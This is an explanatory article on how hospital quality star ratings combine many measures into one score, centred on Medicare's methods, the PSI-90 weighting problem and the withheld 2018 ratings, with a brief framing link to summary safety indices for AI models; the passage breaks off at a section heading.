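# Hospital quality star ratings and what they teach about summary safety ratings for AI models

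## How many measurements become one rating

A hospital star rating is a single score, usually one to five stars, that a government or private body calculates from many measurements of a hospital's care. These measurements, called measures, include death rates, infection rates and the share of patients who would recommend the hospital. The overall score is called a composite rating, and it can be stars, a letter grade or a number. Health systems publish composite ratings so that patients can compare providers, and some governments and insurers pay providers according to them.

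The best-known schemes are all less than thirty years old:

- 2001: England's National Health Service (NHS) begins to give hospitals stars, and continues until 2005.
- 2008: Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for older people, begins to rate nursing homes with stars.
- 2012: The Leapfrog Group, a US non-profit that large employers founded, publishes its first letter grades for hospital safety. Medicare starts to pay star-based bonuses to Medicare Advantage plans, the private insurance plans that it funds.
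- 2016: Medicare publishes its first overall stars for hospitals.
- 2021: Medicare changes the method behind the hospital stars.

Summary safety ratings for AI are newer, and private organisations issue them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies in six domains twice a year, with help from an independent expert panel. The Systemic Risk Index and AILuminate, which is from the industry consortium MLCommons, compute their grades from tests of models. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) announced another index, which combines four public evaluations with one of the firm's own to measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

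### The case for a single score

A patient choosing a hospital may face dozens of measures. *Understanding and using comparative healthcare information* (Zwijnenberg, Hendriks and colleagues, 2012) summarises earlier research on decision-making suggesting that people can weigh about four to six attributes at once. Given more, they tend to base their choice on only part of the information, or they ignore it.

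Cerully, Parker and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Patients’ Choice of Clinician by Including Roll-up Measures*, tested whether summary scores help. They had 550 members of an internet panel choose a clinician on one of three versions of a mock website. Among people who saw only detailed scores, 36.3% picked a clinician who performed worse than others on the site, compared with 23.4% of those who saw only summary scores and 25.6% of those who saw both. Adding the detail underneath a summary therefore seems to make choices only slightly worse.

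The evidence is mixed. In their own experiment, Zwijnenberg and colleagues showed 414 people 3, 7, 11 or 15 aspects of three hospitals. The amount of information had no effect on which hospital people chose and only a slight effect on how well they understood the table. But the test was easy because, as the researchers report, one hospital scored at least as high as the others on every aspect, so readers could find the right answer from almost any part of the table. The experiment also didn't show anyone a summary score.

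Combining measures can also make scores more statistically reliable. *Composite Measures of Health Care Provider Performance* (Shwartz, Restuccia and Rosen, 2015) describes a study of 27 measures in nine US health plans. The study counted a score as reliable if at least 70% of the variation came from differences between physicians and the rest from chance. On the best single measure, 8% of physicians had enough patients for a reliable score. On a composite of all the measures, 15% to 20% did, so most physicians still had too few patients.

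Providers tend to like composites less, because a hospital that wants to improve has to know what went wrong. *Reporting Summary Scores for CAHPS® and Other Measures of Quality* (2015), from the US government's health research agency, AHRQ, notes that many providers feel summary scores obscure parts of their performance. The Health Foundation, an English charity, reviewed quality measures for general practice and advised against using composite scores for it at all.

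### Two hospitals and four rules

Suppose hospital A scores 90 out of 100 on safety and 50 on survival, and hospital B scores 60 on safety and 75 on survival. Which hospital rates higher depends on the rule for combining the two scores, including the weight of each measure, which is the share of the overall score that it contributes.

| Rule | Hospital A | Hospital B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 70 | 67.5 | A |
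| Average, weights 0.4 (safety) and 0.6 (survival) | 66 | 69 | B |
| Square root of the two scores multiplied | 67.1 | 67.1 | Tie |
| Lowest score only | 50 | 60 | B |

If *w* is the weight on safety, A's average is 50 + 40*w* and B's is 75 − 15*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 5/11, or about 0.45. Someone who thinks safety deserves 46% of the rating will therefore prefer A, and someone who thinks it deserves 45% will prefer B. Evidence probably couldn't show which of those two weights is right.

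The rules also differ in how far they let good results on one measure offset bad results on another, which is called compensation. Profit, Typpo and colleagues (2010) distinguish three degrees in *Improving benchmarking by using an explicit framework*. Adding scores allows full compensation. With equal weights, A can make up for each point it loses on survival with one more point on safety. Multiplying scores allows partial compensation, because a low score lowers the product more than a high score raises it. Rules that require a minimum on every measure, or use only the worst score, allow no compensation.

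They object to full compensation because a provider with an "average" rating may be poor at the service a particular patient needs. A's 90 on safety is little help to a patient facing a dangerous operation if its survival score is 50. But strict rules also have drawbacks. An all-or-none measure, which counts a patient as a success only if the patient received every recommended treatment, may lead doctors to give treatments of tiny benefit just to complete the set.

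Averaging favours hospitals that perform consistently across measures. Shwartz and colleagues describe how researchers sorted 577 US hospitals into fifths on each of five measures, then ranked them by the sum. Many hospitals in the top 5% on this composite were in the best fifth on only two of the five measures. Whether such a hospital is a "high performer" depends on what the rating is supposed to mean.

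### One underlying quality or a list of priorities

There are two kinds of composite rating. One kind, which Shwartz and colleagues call reflective, treats each measure as a sign of one underlying quality. They compare this quality to mathematical ability, which helps a student do well on many mathematics tests and exists whichever tests the school sets. If the measures share one underlying quality, they should rise and fall together, and a rating can give more weight to those that correlate strongly with the rest, because they are better signs of that quality. Medicare's hospital stars worked this way from 2016 to 2020. They used a latent variable model, a statistical model that estimates one unobserved quality from the correlations among several measures.

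The other kind, called formative, resembles socioeconomic status. Education, income, occupation and residence together define the term, so dropping one of them changes its meaning. The measures need not correlate at all, so the weights have to be justified by arguments about importance rather than by correlations. Those arguments must address how much a death should count relative to an infection, or an infection relative to a rude nurse.

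Most health composites are formative because measures from different areas of care usually correlate weakly. Weak correlation is a good objection to a reflective rating, but not to a formative one. Critics of a formative rating can object instead that its designers valued the wrong things.

### The choices, and what goes wrong with them

Designers of either kind of rating have to choose measures, put them on a common scale, group and weight them, handle missing data and set the cutoffs between ratings. Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos (2018), in *The problem with composite indicators*, name six common problems: lack of transparency, an unbalanced choice of measures, faults in the underlying measures and data, crude banding of scores, poorly justified weights, and failure to report uncertainty.

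Measures are often chosen because the data are already available. In the version of Medicare's hospital stars that Barclay and colleagues examined, 15 of 57 measures concerned cardiovascular disease, including half of the heavily weighted measures of death and readmission. A hospital could gain more in the ratings by improving care for heart patients than for patients whose illnesses were not measured. Some measures do not apply to every hospital. Specialty hospitals reported fewer measures than general hospitals, and 87% of them received four or five stars, against 28% of all hospitals.

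Some of the measures may be faulty, and combining them into one rating hides the faults. Medicare's readmission measures did not adjust for patients' social circumstances, so hospitals in poor areas could lose stars for reasons outside their control. Measuring blood clots after surgery has a different problem, because a hospital that checks for them more thoroughly finds more and therefore scores worse.

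Standardisation puts measures with different units on a common scale. The usual method is the z-score, which is a hospital's result minus the average for all hospitals, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of results around that average). Standardisation can change the order of hospitals even when the weights stay the same. Suppose the standard deviation across all hospitals is 20 points for safety scores and 10 points for survival scores. A's 30-point lead on safety then equals 1.5 standard deviations and B's 25-point lead on survival equals 2.5, so B now ranks higher if the two measures have equal weights.

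Banding is a cruder way to standardise. An English rating of stroke care gave 100 points to a hospital whose median time to clot-dissolving treatment was under 30 minutes, and 90 points for 30 to 40 minutes. A hospital with a median of 29:59 therefore scored ten points more than one with a median of 30:01. Barclay and colleagues recommend drawing a straight line between the thresholds, so that a median of 37 minutes earns 93 points.

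Most schemes then sort measures into groups, such as safety or patient experience, and weight the groups. The number of measures in a group affects how much each one counts. In a Medicare payment scheme that Shwartz and colleagues describe, twelve clinical process measures made up 20% of the total and five outcome measures made up 30%. For a hospital that reported all of them, each process measure counted for less than 2% of the total and each outcome measure for 6%.

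Weights can also create odd incentives, because preventing harm can worsen a hospital's score. Shwartz and colleagues work through a hospital with three types of adverse event, labelled here as falls, infections and bleeds. It has 20 falls among 100 patients at risk, 40 infections among 60 and 20 bleeds among 40. If each type's weight is its share of all 80 events, the composite event rate is 0.508. When the hospital then prevents ten falls, the composite rises to 0.538, because infections, which have the highest rate, make up a larger share of the remaining events and their weight grows from 0.50 to 0.57.

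PSI-90 is a US composite of patient-safety events and one of the measures in Medicare's hospital star ratings. Its weights came from national totals, so a single hospital could not shift them much. But frequency was still a proxy for harm, and the original version gave pressure ulcers 18 times the weight of hip fractures after surgery.

Equal weights are also a judgement about importance, and they count something double when two measures capture nearly the same thing. How much the choice of method matters varies. Shwartz and colleagues cite a comparison of 16 British family practices on 200 measures, where switching between two ways of averaging moved 56% of practices by more than a quarter of the ranking. They also cite a study of 334 hospitals on six measures of heart-attack care, where two quite different methods ranked hospitals almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93. Weights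 probably matter more when the measures are more varied, which would explain the difference.

Hospitals can use missing data to game a rating, which means raising it without a matching improvement in what it is meant to measure. Many schemes average only the measures that a hospital reports. Under that rule, hospital A could raise its rating from 70 to 90 by withholding its survival score. Profit and colleagues point out that filling the gap with the hospital's own average creates the same incentive, while assuming the worst score penalises hospitals that lost data by accident. They favour multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values estimated from the rest of the data, but concede that even sophisticated methods may overrate a hospital that withholds results on purpose.

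### Cut points and chance

A cut point is the score that separates one star or grade from the next. If four stars start at 70, an equal-weight average gives A four stars and B three. If they start at 65, both get four. B's extra star would be a reclassification, a change of category caused by the method rather than by performance.

Chance can also change a hospital's rating, because its death rate in any one year depends partly on luck and a small shift can move it across a cut point. Barclay and colleagues cite simulations in which about 30% of US hospitals would change their Medicare star rating from one year to the next through chance alone. Shwartz and colleagues studied 112 nursing homes for US veterans. Of the five homes that had only just reached four stars, four had more than a 40% chance of really belonging at three stars or lower.

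Chance affects small hospitals' results most, so some schemes use shrinkage, which moves each hospital's result towards the average for all hospitals, and moves it further when the hospital has few patients. This makes the estimates steadier, but it also makes both excellent and dangerous small hospitals look ordinary.

Showing a rating's uncertainty as a range is not much use to a patient comparing a hospital that has "between two and four stars" with one that has "between three and five". Barclay and colleagues suggest that designers might instead state the probability that a rating is correct, too high or too low.

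### Current practice

In *Methods to derive composite indicators used for quality and safety measurement*, McDonnell, Dullat and colleagues (2026) examined how fully designers explain these choices. They reviewed 390 publications from 2000 to early 2025, of which 325 developed a composite. They divided development into eleven stages, from the theory behind the rating to its review after launch, and scored each publication from 0 to 2 on how fully it reported the first ten. The average score was 1.85 for data analysis and 1.54 for the selection of measures, but only 0.71 for missing data and 0.74 for uncertainty. Only 52 of the 325 publications earned full marks on missing data, and 64 on uncertainty. The scores reflect what researchers reported, so some who scored low may still have done careful work.

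*Composite measures of quality of health care* (Kara, Valentin and colleagues, 2022) found much the same in 145 publications on composite measures of treatment processes. A quarter of the publications gave a reason for their choice of method, and 15% discussed its limitations. Of the 118 publications where weights were relevant, 107 used equal weights.

Official schemes were not clearly better. Of the five that Barclay and colleagues compared, only PSI-90 had a published test of whether different weights would change the results. For the English stroke rating, they searched two official websites and found no comprehensive account of the method.

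## Medicare's hospital stars, 2016 to 2020: weights estimated from the data

Medicare used a statistical model to set many of the weights in its first hospital star ratings. The model, not agency staff, determined how much a bloodstream infection counted compared with a complication after a knee replacement. It estimated these weights from the correlations among hospitals' results, and estimated them again for every release. In 2018 the ratings shifted so much that Medicare withheld a set that hospitals had already seen.

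*Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating on Hospital Compare Public Input Request* (2019) is the most detailed official account of the episode. It is a consultation document by YNHHSC/CORE, the Yale research centre that developed the stars under contract to Medicare.

### From 57 measures to five stars

The calculation had six steps:

1. Medicare selected 57 measures from Hospital Compare, its public website on hospital quality, and standardised them.
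2. It sorted the measures into seven groups.
3. It fitted a separate latent variable model to each group, which gave every hospital a score for that group.
4. It averaged the group scores. Mortality, Safety of Care, Readmission and Patient Experience had a weight of 22% each. Effectiveness of Care, Timeliness of Care and Efficient Use of Medical Imaging had 4% each.
5. It set aside hospitals that reported too few measures for a public rating.
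6. It used a clustering algorithm to sort the remaining hospitals into five categories.

The model therefore set only the weights inside each group. The 22% and 4% were judgements. YNHHSC/CORE's *Hospital Quality Star Rating on Hospital Compare Public Input Period* (2017), an earlier consultation, calls them a policy decision. The centre adapted them from a Medicare programme that ties hospital payments to quality. Its advisers had argued that outcomes such as deaths should count for more than whether staff followed a recommended process.

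*An Efficient Frontier Approach to Scoring and Ranking Hospital Performance* (Adelman, 2020) explains that the parties Medicare consulted could accept weights for the groups of measures, but that it was unclear how to weight the individual measures within each group rationally. The set of measures also changed over time. By estimating these weights from the data with a model, Medicare could add or drop a measure without reopening an argument about all the others.

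YNHHSC/CORE also argues that the model can score hospitals that report different sets of measures. The model gives more influence to results based on many patients and to measures that agree with one another. The centre concedes that, because the weights depend on each new batch of data, a hospital can't easily tell how a change in its results will affect its stars.

### The latent variable model

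Each group's model rests on one equation:

*Y*ⱼₕ = *μ*ⱼ + *γ*ⱼ*α*ₕ + *e*ⱼₕ

*Y*ⱼₕ is the standardised result of hospital *h* on measure *j*, with higher numbers for better care. The latent variable *α*ₕ is the hospital's unobserved quality in that group of measures, and it has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one across hospitals. *μ*ⱼ is the expected result on the measure for a hospital of average quality. The loading *γ*ⱼ is how far the expected result rises when quality rises by one standard deviation. The error term *e*ⱼₕ covers everything else that affects the result, including luck, and has an average of zero and a variance of *σ*ⱼ². The values of *μ*ⱼ, *γ*ⱼ and *σ*ⱼ² are the same for all hospitals.

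Since nobody can observe *α*ₕ, the loadings have to be estimated from the correlations among the measures. If one quality drives two standardised measures with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5, the correlation between them should be 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40. Software can find the loadings that best fit the observed correlations. In Medicare's version, hospitals with many patients on a measure had more influence on the estimation, which took no account of how badly an event harms a patient.

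### A loading is not a weight

YNHHSC/CORE describes a loading as a measure's contribution to the group score, which makes it sound like a weight. But the software needs a second formula to turn a hospital's results into a score:

estimated *α*ₕ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼₕ(*γ*ⱼ/*σ*ⱼ²)(*Y*ⱼₕ − *μ*ⱼ) ÷ (1 + Σⱼ *w*ⱼₕ*γ*ⱼ²/*σ*ⱼ²)

Here *w*ⱼₕ is the hospital's number of patients on the measure relative to the average hospital, and Σⱼ sums over all the measures the hospital reports. The part after the division sign is the same for every measure, so a measure's influence depends on *w*ⱼₕ*γ*ⱼ/*σ*ⱼ². A high loading *γ*ⱼ increases the numerator, and it usually comes with a small error variance *σ*ⱼ², which reduces the denominator.

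Consider a simplified case in which every hospital has the same number of patients on every measure. For standardised measures, *γ*² and *σ*² then add up to 1, and a measure's influence is proportional to its loading divided by (1 − loading²).

| Loading | Relative influence on the score |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 2.22 |
| 0.94 | 8.08 |
| 0.98 | 24.75 |

In a group with one measure loading at 0.94 and seven at 0.20, the formula gives the first measure about 85% of the score. If the loadings themselves were the weights, it would make up 40%. The formula is also very sensitive to changes in loadings near the top of the scale. Lowering the large loading from 0.94 to 0.90 reduces the measure's share to 76%, and raising it to 0.97 increases the share to 92%.

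### PSI-90's hold on Safety of Care

The illustration resembles Medicare's Safety of Care group, which had eight measures: PSI-90, complications after hip and knee replacements, and six types of hospital infection. YNHHSC/CORE reports that PSI-90's loading had historically been above 0.90, while no other measure had a loading above 0.20.

In February 2019, PSI-90 had a loading of 0.90 in the Safety of Care group, hip-and-knee complications had 0.20, and the six infection measures had between 0.01 and 0.07. Under the simplified formula, PSI-90 made up 92% of the group score. Safety of Care made up 22% of the overall rating, so PSI-90 accounted for about a fifth of that rating, more than the three groups weighted at 4% each combined.

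The real model was even more lopsided. Du, Li and colleagues (2019), two of whom worked at the centre that developed the stars, fitted it to Medicare's 2019 data in *Latent Variable Model for Multivariate Data with Measure-specific Sample Weights*. They estimated PSI-90's error variance at zero. The formula divides by that variance, so PSI-90 determines the whole safety score of any hospital that reports it. They found the same for the hospital-wide readmission measure in the Readmission group. Two of the 57 measures could therefore determine the scores of groups worth 44% of the rating.

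A hospital that didn't report PSI-90 could have infection rates far worse than average and still get a nearly average safety score. Suppose a hospital reported only the six infection measures and was two standard deviations worse than average on every one. With the February 2019 loadings and equal patient volumes, its safety score would be only about 0.42 standard deviations below average.

One reason for the imbalance is that the eight measures don't have much in common. YNHHSC/CORE checked this with factor analysis, which is used to find underlying factors that could explain why measures vary together. Each factor has an eigenvalue, the amount of variation it captures. As a guide, the centre wanted a group's largest eigenvalue to be more than three times its second largest. In July 2018 the ratio was 9.55 for Mortality but 2.34 for Safety of Care.

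Mortality's loadings were also more even, from about 0.3 to 0.75. This makes sense, because a hospital that is good at keeping heart patients alive may well do the same for pneumonia patients, while one with few infections after colon surgery doesn't necessarily have few blood clots. Safety of Care was therefore closer to a list of priorities than to a set of measures that all reflect one quality.

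Adelman extends the criticism to the other groups. He points out that the main factor in a typical group explained only 20% to 40% of the variation, whereas analysts generally look for at least 70% to 90%.

Some loadings were negative, so a better result on the measure would lower the hospital's score. YNHHSC/CORE found between one and three such measures in each early release, all with loadings so close to zero that chance could explain them. The practical effect was small, but a safety rating that penalises a hospital even slightly for preventing infections is hard to defend.

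### The withheld ratings of July 2018

In May 2018 Medicare gave hospitals a private preview of the ratings it planned to publish in July. Rush University Medical Center in Chicago learned that it would fall from five stars to three. According to Chicago Booth's *A Problem with Hospital Ratings*, the same data indicated that Rush had improved in many areas.

Rush investigated with help from the University of Chicago Medicine, the Association of American Medical Colleges and Vizient, a company that analyses hospital data, and concluded that Medicare had been miscalculating the stars since 2016. According to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, Rush complained that the ratings had relied first on PSI-90 and then on hip-and-knee complications for nearly all of a hospital's safety performance, instead of weighting the eight safety measures equally.

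Medicare rejected this. Hospital Peer Review's *Medical Center Says CMS Star Ratings Miscalculated* (2018) quotes a Medicare spokesperson as saying that "no analysis to date has demonstrated any miscalculations". (CMS is the agency that runs Medicare.) But in June Medicare postponed the July ratings, and it never published them.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Medicare had promised that the model would set the weights, not that they would be equal, so unequal weights weren't in themselves a miscalculation. But Rush was right that most of the safety measures hardly counted. Janis Orlowski of the medical colleges' association told Hospital Peer Review that some hospitals had reduced their infections, but a minor difference in hip-and-knee complications outweighed the improvement.

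YNHHSC/CORE later calculated that 152 of 3,630 hospitals (4.2%) would have moved by two stars or more between December 2017 and July 2018, split almost evenly between rises and falls. In the previous two periods, the figures were 1.9% and 0.8%. The centre attributed the shifts to changes in the underlying measures. PSI-90 had changed the most. It now used a new system of diagnosis codes and data from an entirely new period, and its component weights now reflected how much harm each event does.

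Sources disagree about the loadings for July 2018. In the figures YNHHSC/CORE published, PSI-90 still had by far the largest loading, at 0.88, compared with 0.20 for hip-and-knee complications and 0.05 or less for the infection measures. Adelman, however, states that most of the safety weight moved from PSI-90 to hip-and-knee complications in that release, and Hospital Peer Review reports that Rush dated the move to December 2017.

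The centre seems to have recalculated those figures with a revised method. Its table gives infections after hysterectomy a loading of +0.04, but elsewhere in the document the July 2018 loading for that measure is significantly negative (−0.01 in one sentence and −0.04 in another). The centre also found that hospitals' safety scores correlated much less between December 2017 and July 2018 than between any earlier pair of releases, which fits Adelman's account better than it fits the table.

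Medicare made two changes before it published new ratings in February 2019. It decided to remove any measure with a significantly negative loading. For infection measures, it also stopped using a hospital's expected number of infections as the patient volume and instead used the number of procedures, patient days or days with a device such as a catheter. PSI-90 dominated again, and Rush received four stars.

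### Why the weights could flip

Adelman shows that such jumps are built into a model with a single latent variable. In his first example, a group has four measures. A correlates with B, and C correlates with D, but the two pairs are uncorrelated with each other. One latent variable can't represent both pairs, so the best-fitting model uses the pair with the stronger correlation and gives the other no weight. If A and B correlate at 0.501 and C and D at 0.499, only A and B get weight, and swapping the two correlations moves all the weight to C and D. Adelman calls this "knife-edge" instability.

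A hospital can then improve on every measure and still score lower. Suppose it is 2 standard deviations above average on A and B and average on C and D. While A and B are the pair that counts, its average on that pair is 2. It then improves to 2.2 on A and B and to 0.5 on C and D, but a tiny change in national correlations, which the hospital has no control over, makes C and D the pair that counts. Its average on the pair that counts falls to 0.5.

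His second example shows how one measure can take all the weight. Measure A has a correlation of 0.5 with both B and C. A single underlying quality can produce these correlations only if B and C have a correlation of at least 0.25 with each other. If their actual correlation is lower, the best-fitting model sets A's error variance to zero and, in effect, treats A as quality itself. B and C then get no weight, even if both record serious harm to many patients.

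Uneven patient volumes make the problem worse. Du and colleagues simulated 1,000 hospitals with three equally correlated measures. With equal volumes, each measure had a loading of about 0.71. They then made volumes more uneven on the first measure than on the other two, with a few hospitals having very large numbers of patients. Its loading rose to 0.85 and the others fell to 0.67. For a hospital with average volumes, the first measure would then make up about 60% of the score instead of a third, even though its correlation with the others hadn't increased.

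In the real safety data, volumes varied much more for PSI-90 and hip-and-knee complications than for infections. Du and colleagues found that the model had two competing solutions, because either of those two measures could have an error variance of zero. The solution in which PSI-90 dominated fitted their data better. A switch between the two solutions could plausibly explain July 2018, though they didn't test this on that release.

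YNHHSC/CORE tried other ways of accounting for patient volumes. The table shows how the loadings changed in the February 2019 data. The second column uses the logarithm of the volume, which shrinks the gap between large and small hospitals. The third uses the width of each result's confidence interval, a direct measure of its precision.

| Safety measure | Volume (the method in use) | Logarithm of volume | Confidence interval | No volume weighting |
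|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI-90 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Hip-and-knee complications | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Bloodstream infections from central lines | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Urinary infections from catheters | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Infections after colon surgery | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Infections after hysterectomy | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| MRSA infections | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
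| *C. difficile* infections | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

PSI-90 goes from the dominant measure to one of the least important, even though the hospitals and their results are the same. Estimating the weights from the data was meant to avoid an arbitrary choice, but the weights depended heavily on a technical setting that few patients or hospital managers would have noticed. The confidence-interval method fitted the safety data best, and most of the technical advisers favoured it. But most measures outside the outcome groups have no confidence intervals, and the change would have altered many hospitals' ratings.

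The centre also tried splitting Safety of Care into a medical and a surgical group. In one version, it replaced PSI-90 with its ten components and recalculated earlier releases, but the loadings in the surgical group were still unstable. The loading for hip-and-knee complications was 0.42 in July 2017, 0.98 in December 2017 and 0.43 in July 2018. Over the same three releases, the loading for respiratory failure after surgery fell from 0.31 to 0.06, then rose to 0.24. The advisers generally opposed both this version and one that kept PSI-90.

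### Clustering and the corrections of 2017

The last step used k-means clustering to turn each hospital's overall score into stars. The algorithm starts with five centres on the scale of scores and assigns each hospital to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average score of its hospitals, assigns the hospitals again, and repeats until no hospital changes category. The cut point between two neighbouring categories ends up halfway between their centres.

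Medicare chose this method so that the data would determine the cut points. But Adelman's analysis of the December 2017 data shows that the scores form a smooth, bell-shaped curve, which has no natural gaps. The cut points also move when other hospitals' scores change. For example, if the three-star centre is at 0 and the four-star centre is at 0.4, four stars begin at 0.2. If other hospitals improve and both centres rise by 0.1, the cut point rises to 0.3, and a hospital that stays at 0.25 drops from four stars to three.

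In the first releases, the algorithm stopped after one round, before it had finished, because YNHHSC/CORE had used the default setting of its statistical software. In 2017 it proposed letting the algorithm run to the end, leaving out hospitals that wouldn't receive a public rating, and no longer pulling extreme scores towards the middle before clustering. It tested these changes together on data from December 2016.

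| Stars | Hospitals, original method | Hospitals, corrected method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 208 |
| 2 | 694 | 721 |
| 3 | 1,794 | 1,170 |
| 4 | 946 | 1,140 |
| 5 | 83 | 390 |

Changing a software setting more than quadrupled the number of five-star hospitals, although no hospital's care had changed. The centre writes that 698 hospitals moved, none by more than one star. That can't be right if the table is, because the table implies that at least 1,027 hospitals, or 28%, moved.

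Medicare adopted a new formula in December 2017, after a five-month delay that followed complaints from the American Hospital Association. Healthcare Dive reported that 9.1% of hospitals received five stars in that month's ratings, compared with 1.7% under the earlier method.

A related dispute concerned the model's precision. To estimate the loadings, the software has to average over every possible value of each hospital's unobserved quality, which requires an integral. The original program approximated the integral by quadrature, which adds up values at a fixed set of points and can be inaccurate unless there are many of them. In 2017 the centre proposed a version that moves the points to where they contribute most to the integral, and in 2019 it proposed an exact formula that takes seconds instead of hours.

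YNHHSC/CORE reports that the exact formula changed loadings only in the third or fourth decimal place. In its response to the consultation, the American Hospital Association (2019) still declined to support the formula without more evidence and asked Medicare to have outside experts check the whole calculation. It also argued that the model "over-fits" the data, meaning it follows quirks of one dataset too closely.

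The association had an interest in discrediting ratings that many of its members disliked, but its request for an outside check was reasonable after the clustering error. More accurate calculation probably wouldn't have solved the main problem, because Du and colleagues used exact methods and still found that PSI-90 dominated the safety score. Calculations that use an exact formula can also reach the wrong one of two competing solutions, and YNHHSC/CORE acknowledges that they still need suitable starting values.

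### Chance

Many ratings would have been unstable even with a steadier model. In simulations that Barclay and colleagues cite, chance alone changes the ratings of about 30% of hospitals each year, by one star or more. Medicare showed patients the stars without any indication of this uncertainty.

One remedy is to include older data. YNHHSC/CORE tested a score that took 75% from the current release and 25% from the previous one. For July 2018, this would have cut the number of hospitals moving by two or more stars from 152 to 49. An equal blend would have cut it to 15.

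A blended score is more stable, but it takes longer to show that a hospital has recently become dangerous. The centre's patient advisers opposed blending because they thought older data could mislead people, and the technical and hospital advisers also preferred current data. Other suggestions included half stars, three categories instead of five, and one release a year instead of two. Half stars would make each jump smaller but create more cut points for hospitals to cross.

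### Adelman's alternative and fixed weights

Adelman proposes a method that doesn't use correlations. It compares each hospital with the best performers and gives each hospital its own weights.

The method starts with an imaginary ideal hospital that matches the best result in the country on every measure. It then constructs a more realistic benchmark, a blend of real hospitals that lies between the hospital under review and the ideal. It chooses the weights that bring the hospital's score as close as possible to the benchmark's, using the same weights for both. If several sets of weights do this equally well, it uses the set that gives the hospital the highest score.

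Without limits on the weights, a hospital with the country's best result on one measure could put all its weight on that measure. Adelman therefore keeps Medicare's group weights and requires the weights inside each group to reflect roughly how many patients each measure affects. If a hospital doesn't report a measure, that measure's weight moves to the ones it does report.

He proves that a hospital that gets no worse on any measure can't receive a lower score, as long as the best national results and the limits on the weights stay the same. Its star rating could still fall, because the clustering step could move a cut point. Two hospitals' scores may also differ partly because their weights differ, which would be difficult to explain to a patient choosing between them.

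Adelman tested the method on nearly every rated hospital. About half of the critical access hospitals (rural hospitals with no more than 25 beds) moved to a different fifth of the ranking. Large hospitals still tended to rank lower than small ones, as under Medicare's method, and a similar share of hospitals changed fifths from year to year. His method rules out one alarming kind of fall, but this test gives little reason to expect steadier rankings overall.

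YNHHSC/CORE asked for views on a simpler option, in which Medicare itself would set each measure's weight. Hospitals could then work out how much an improvement would raise their group scores. Many of the technical advisers wanted to explore this, but others doubted that anyone could agree on the weights. The American Hospital Association thought it might be the most promising long-term option and suggested surveying patients about which aspects of care matter most to them. Medicare overhauled the method in 2020. The association notes that the stated aim was to make the ratings more transparent, equitable, stable and predictable.

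## Medicare's hospital stars since 2021: fixed weights and a safety cap

In April 2021, Medicare published its first star ratings without the latent variable model. It now scores each measure group as a simple average, so every measure a hospital reports in a group counts equally. According to AAMC, the association of US medical colleges, Medicare also merged its three minor groups into one, Timely and Effective Care, and began comparing hospitals only with others that report the same number of groups.

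The new method ended the sudden swings in weights that came before Medicare withheld the July 2018 ratings. But the stars still depended heavily on other technical choices, and a hospital with poor safety results could still earn five stars. Medicare introduced a cap on such hospitals' ratings in 2026, and a stricter rule is due in 2027.

### The calculation

CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026), the transcript of a briefing for hospitals by the agency that runs Medicare, sets out the current method. Leaving the cap aside, it has eight steps:

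1. Medicare selects measures that at least 100 hospitals report. There were 49 in 2021 and 52 in 2026.
2. It standardises each measure with z-scores, so that a higher number always means better care.
3. It sorts the measures into five groups: Mortality, Safety of Care, Readmission, Patient Experience, and Timely and Effective Care.
4. It averages the hospital's results in each group.
5. It combines the group scores, with a weight of 0.12 for Timely and Effective Care and 0.22 for each of the others.
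6. It sets aside hospitals that don't report at least three measures in at least three groups. One of those groups must be Mortality or Safety of Care.
7. It divides the remaining hospitals into three peer groups, according to whether they report at least three measures in three, four or all five groups.
8. It runs k-means clustering on the scores in each peer group and gives the five clusters one to five stars.

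For a hospital that reports every group, the overall score is therefore:

0.22 × (Mortality + Safety of Care + Readmission + Patient Experience) + 0.12 × Timely and Effective Care

Safety of Care has the same eight measures as before. In a hospital that reports all eight, each counts for 2.75% of the overall rating, an eighth of the group's 22%. PSI-90 therefore no longer dominates the group. A manager deciding whether to spend money on infection prevention can now see in advance how much each type of infection counts toward the star rating, and a small shift in national correlations can't change those weights.

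The weights still differ between hospitals because the average includes only the measures each hospital reports. A safety measure makes up 7.3% of the rating at a hospital that reports three, but the full 22% at a hospital that reports only one. If a hospital has no safety measures, Medicare scales up the other weights in proportion, to about 28% for each of the three remaining large groups and 15% for Timely and Effective Care.

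A hospital that withheld bad results could gain from these rules, but CMS says hospitals generally can't choose which measures to report. A result is usually missing because the hospital treated too few patients for a reliable figure. Hospitals therefore have less room to game the ratings than they would under a voluntary scheme, but scores based on different measures are no easier to compare.

### Comparing like with like

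Since 2021, Medicare has set separate cut points for each peer group of hospitals to try to remove the advantage that specialty hospitals had under the old method.

In the 2026 ratings, 2,277 hospitals (71%) reported enough measures in all five groups, 749 (23%) in four and 177 (6%) in three. Hospitals with all five groups are more often large, urban teaching hospitals. Of those with three, 63% are critical access hospitals, which are small and rural. The number of groups therefore roughly indicates a hospital's size and type, but a patient with a particular illness may still be comparing hospitals that do quite different work.

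Peer grouping also makes the stars harder for patients to interpret. The website shows all hospitals on the same five-star scale, and Medicare doesn't publish each hospital's peer group, partly because its patient advisers thought this could confuse people. Two neighbouring hospitals can have the same overall score but different stars because their peer groups have different cut points, and a patient comparing them can't tell that this has happened.

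Medicare also kept z-scores and clustering, so a hospital's stars still depend partly on how other hospitals perform. Even a hospital that knows how much each measure counts may not know what score it will need for four stars.

### Recalculating the stars of 3,339 hospitals

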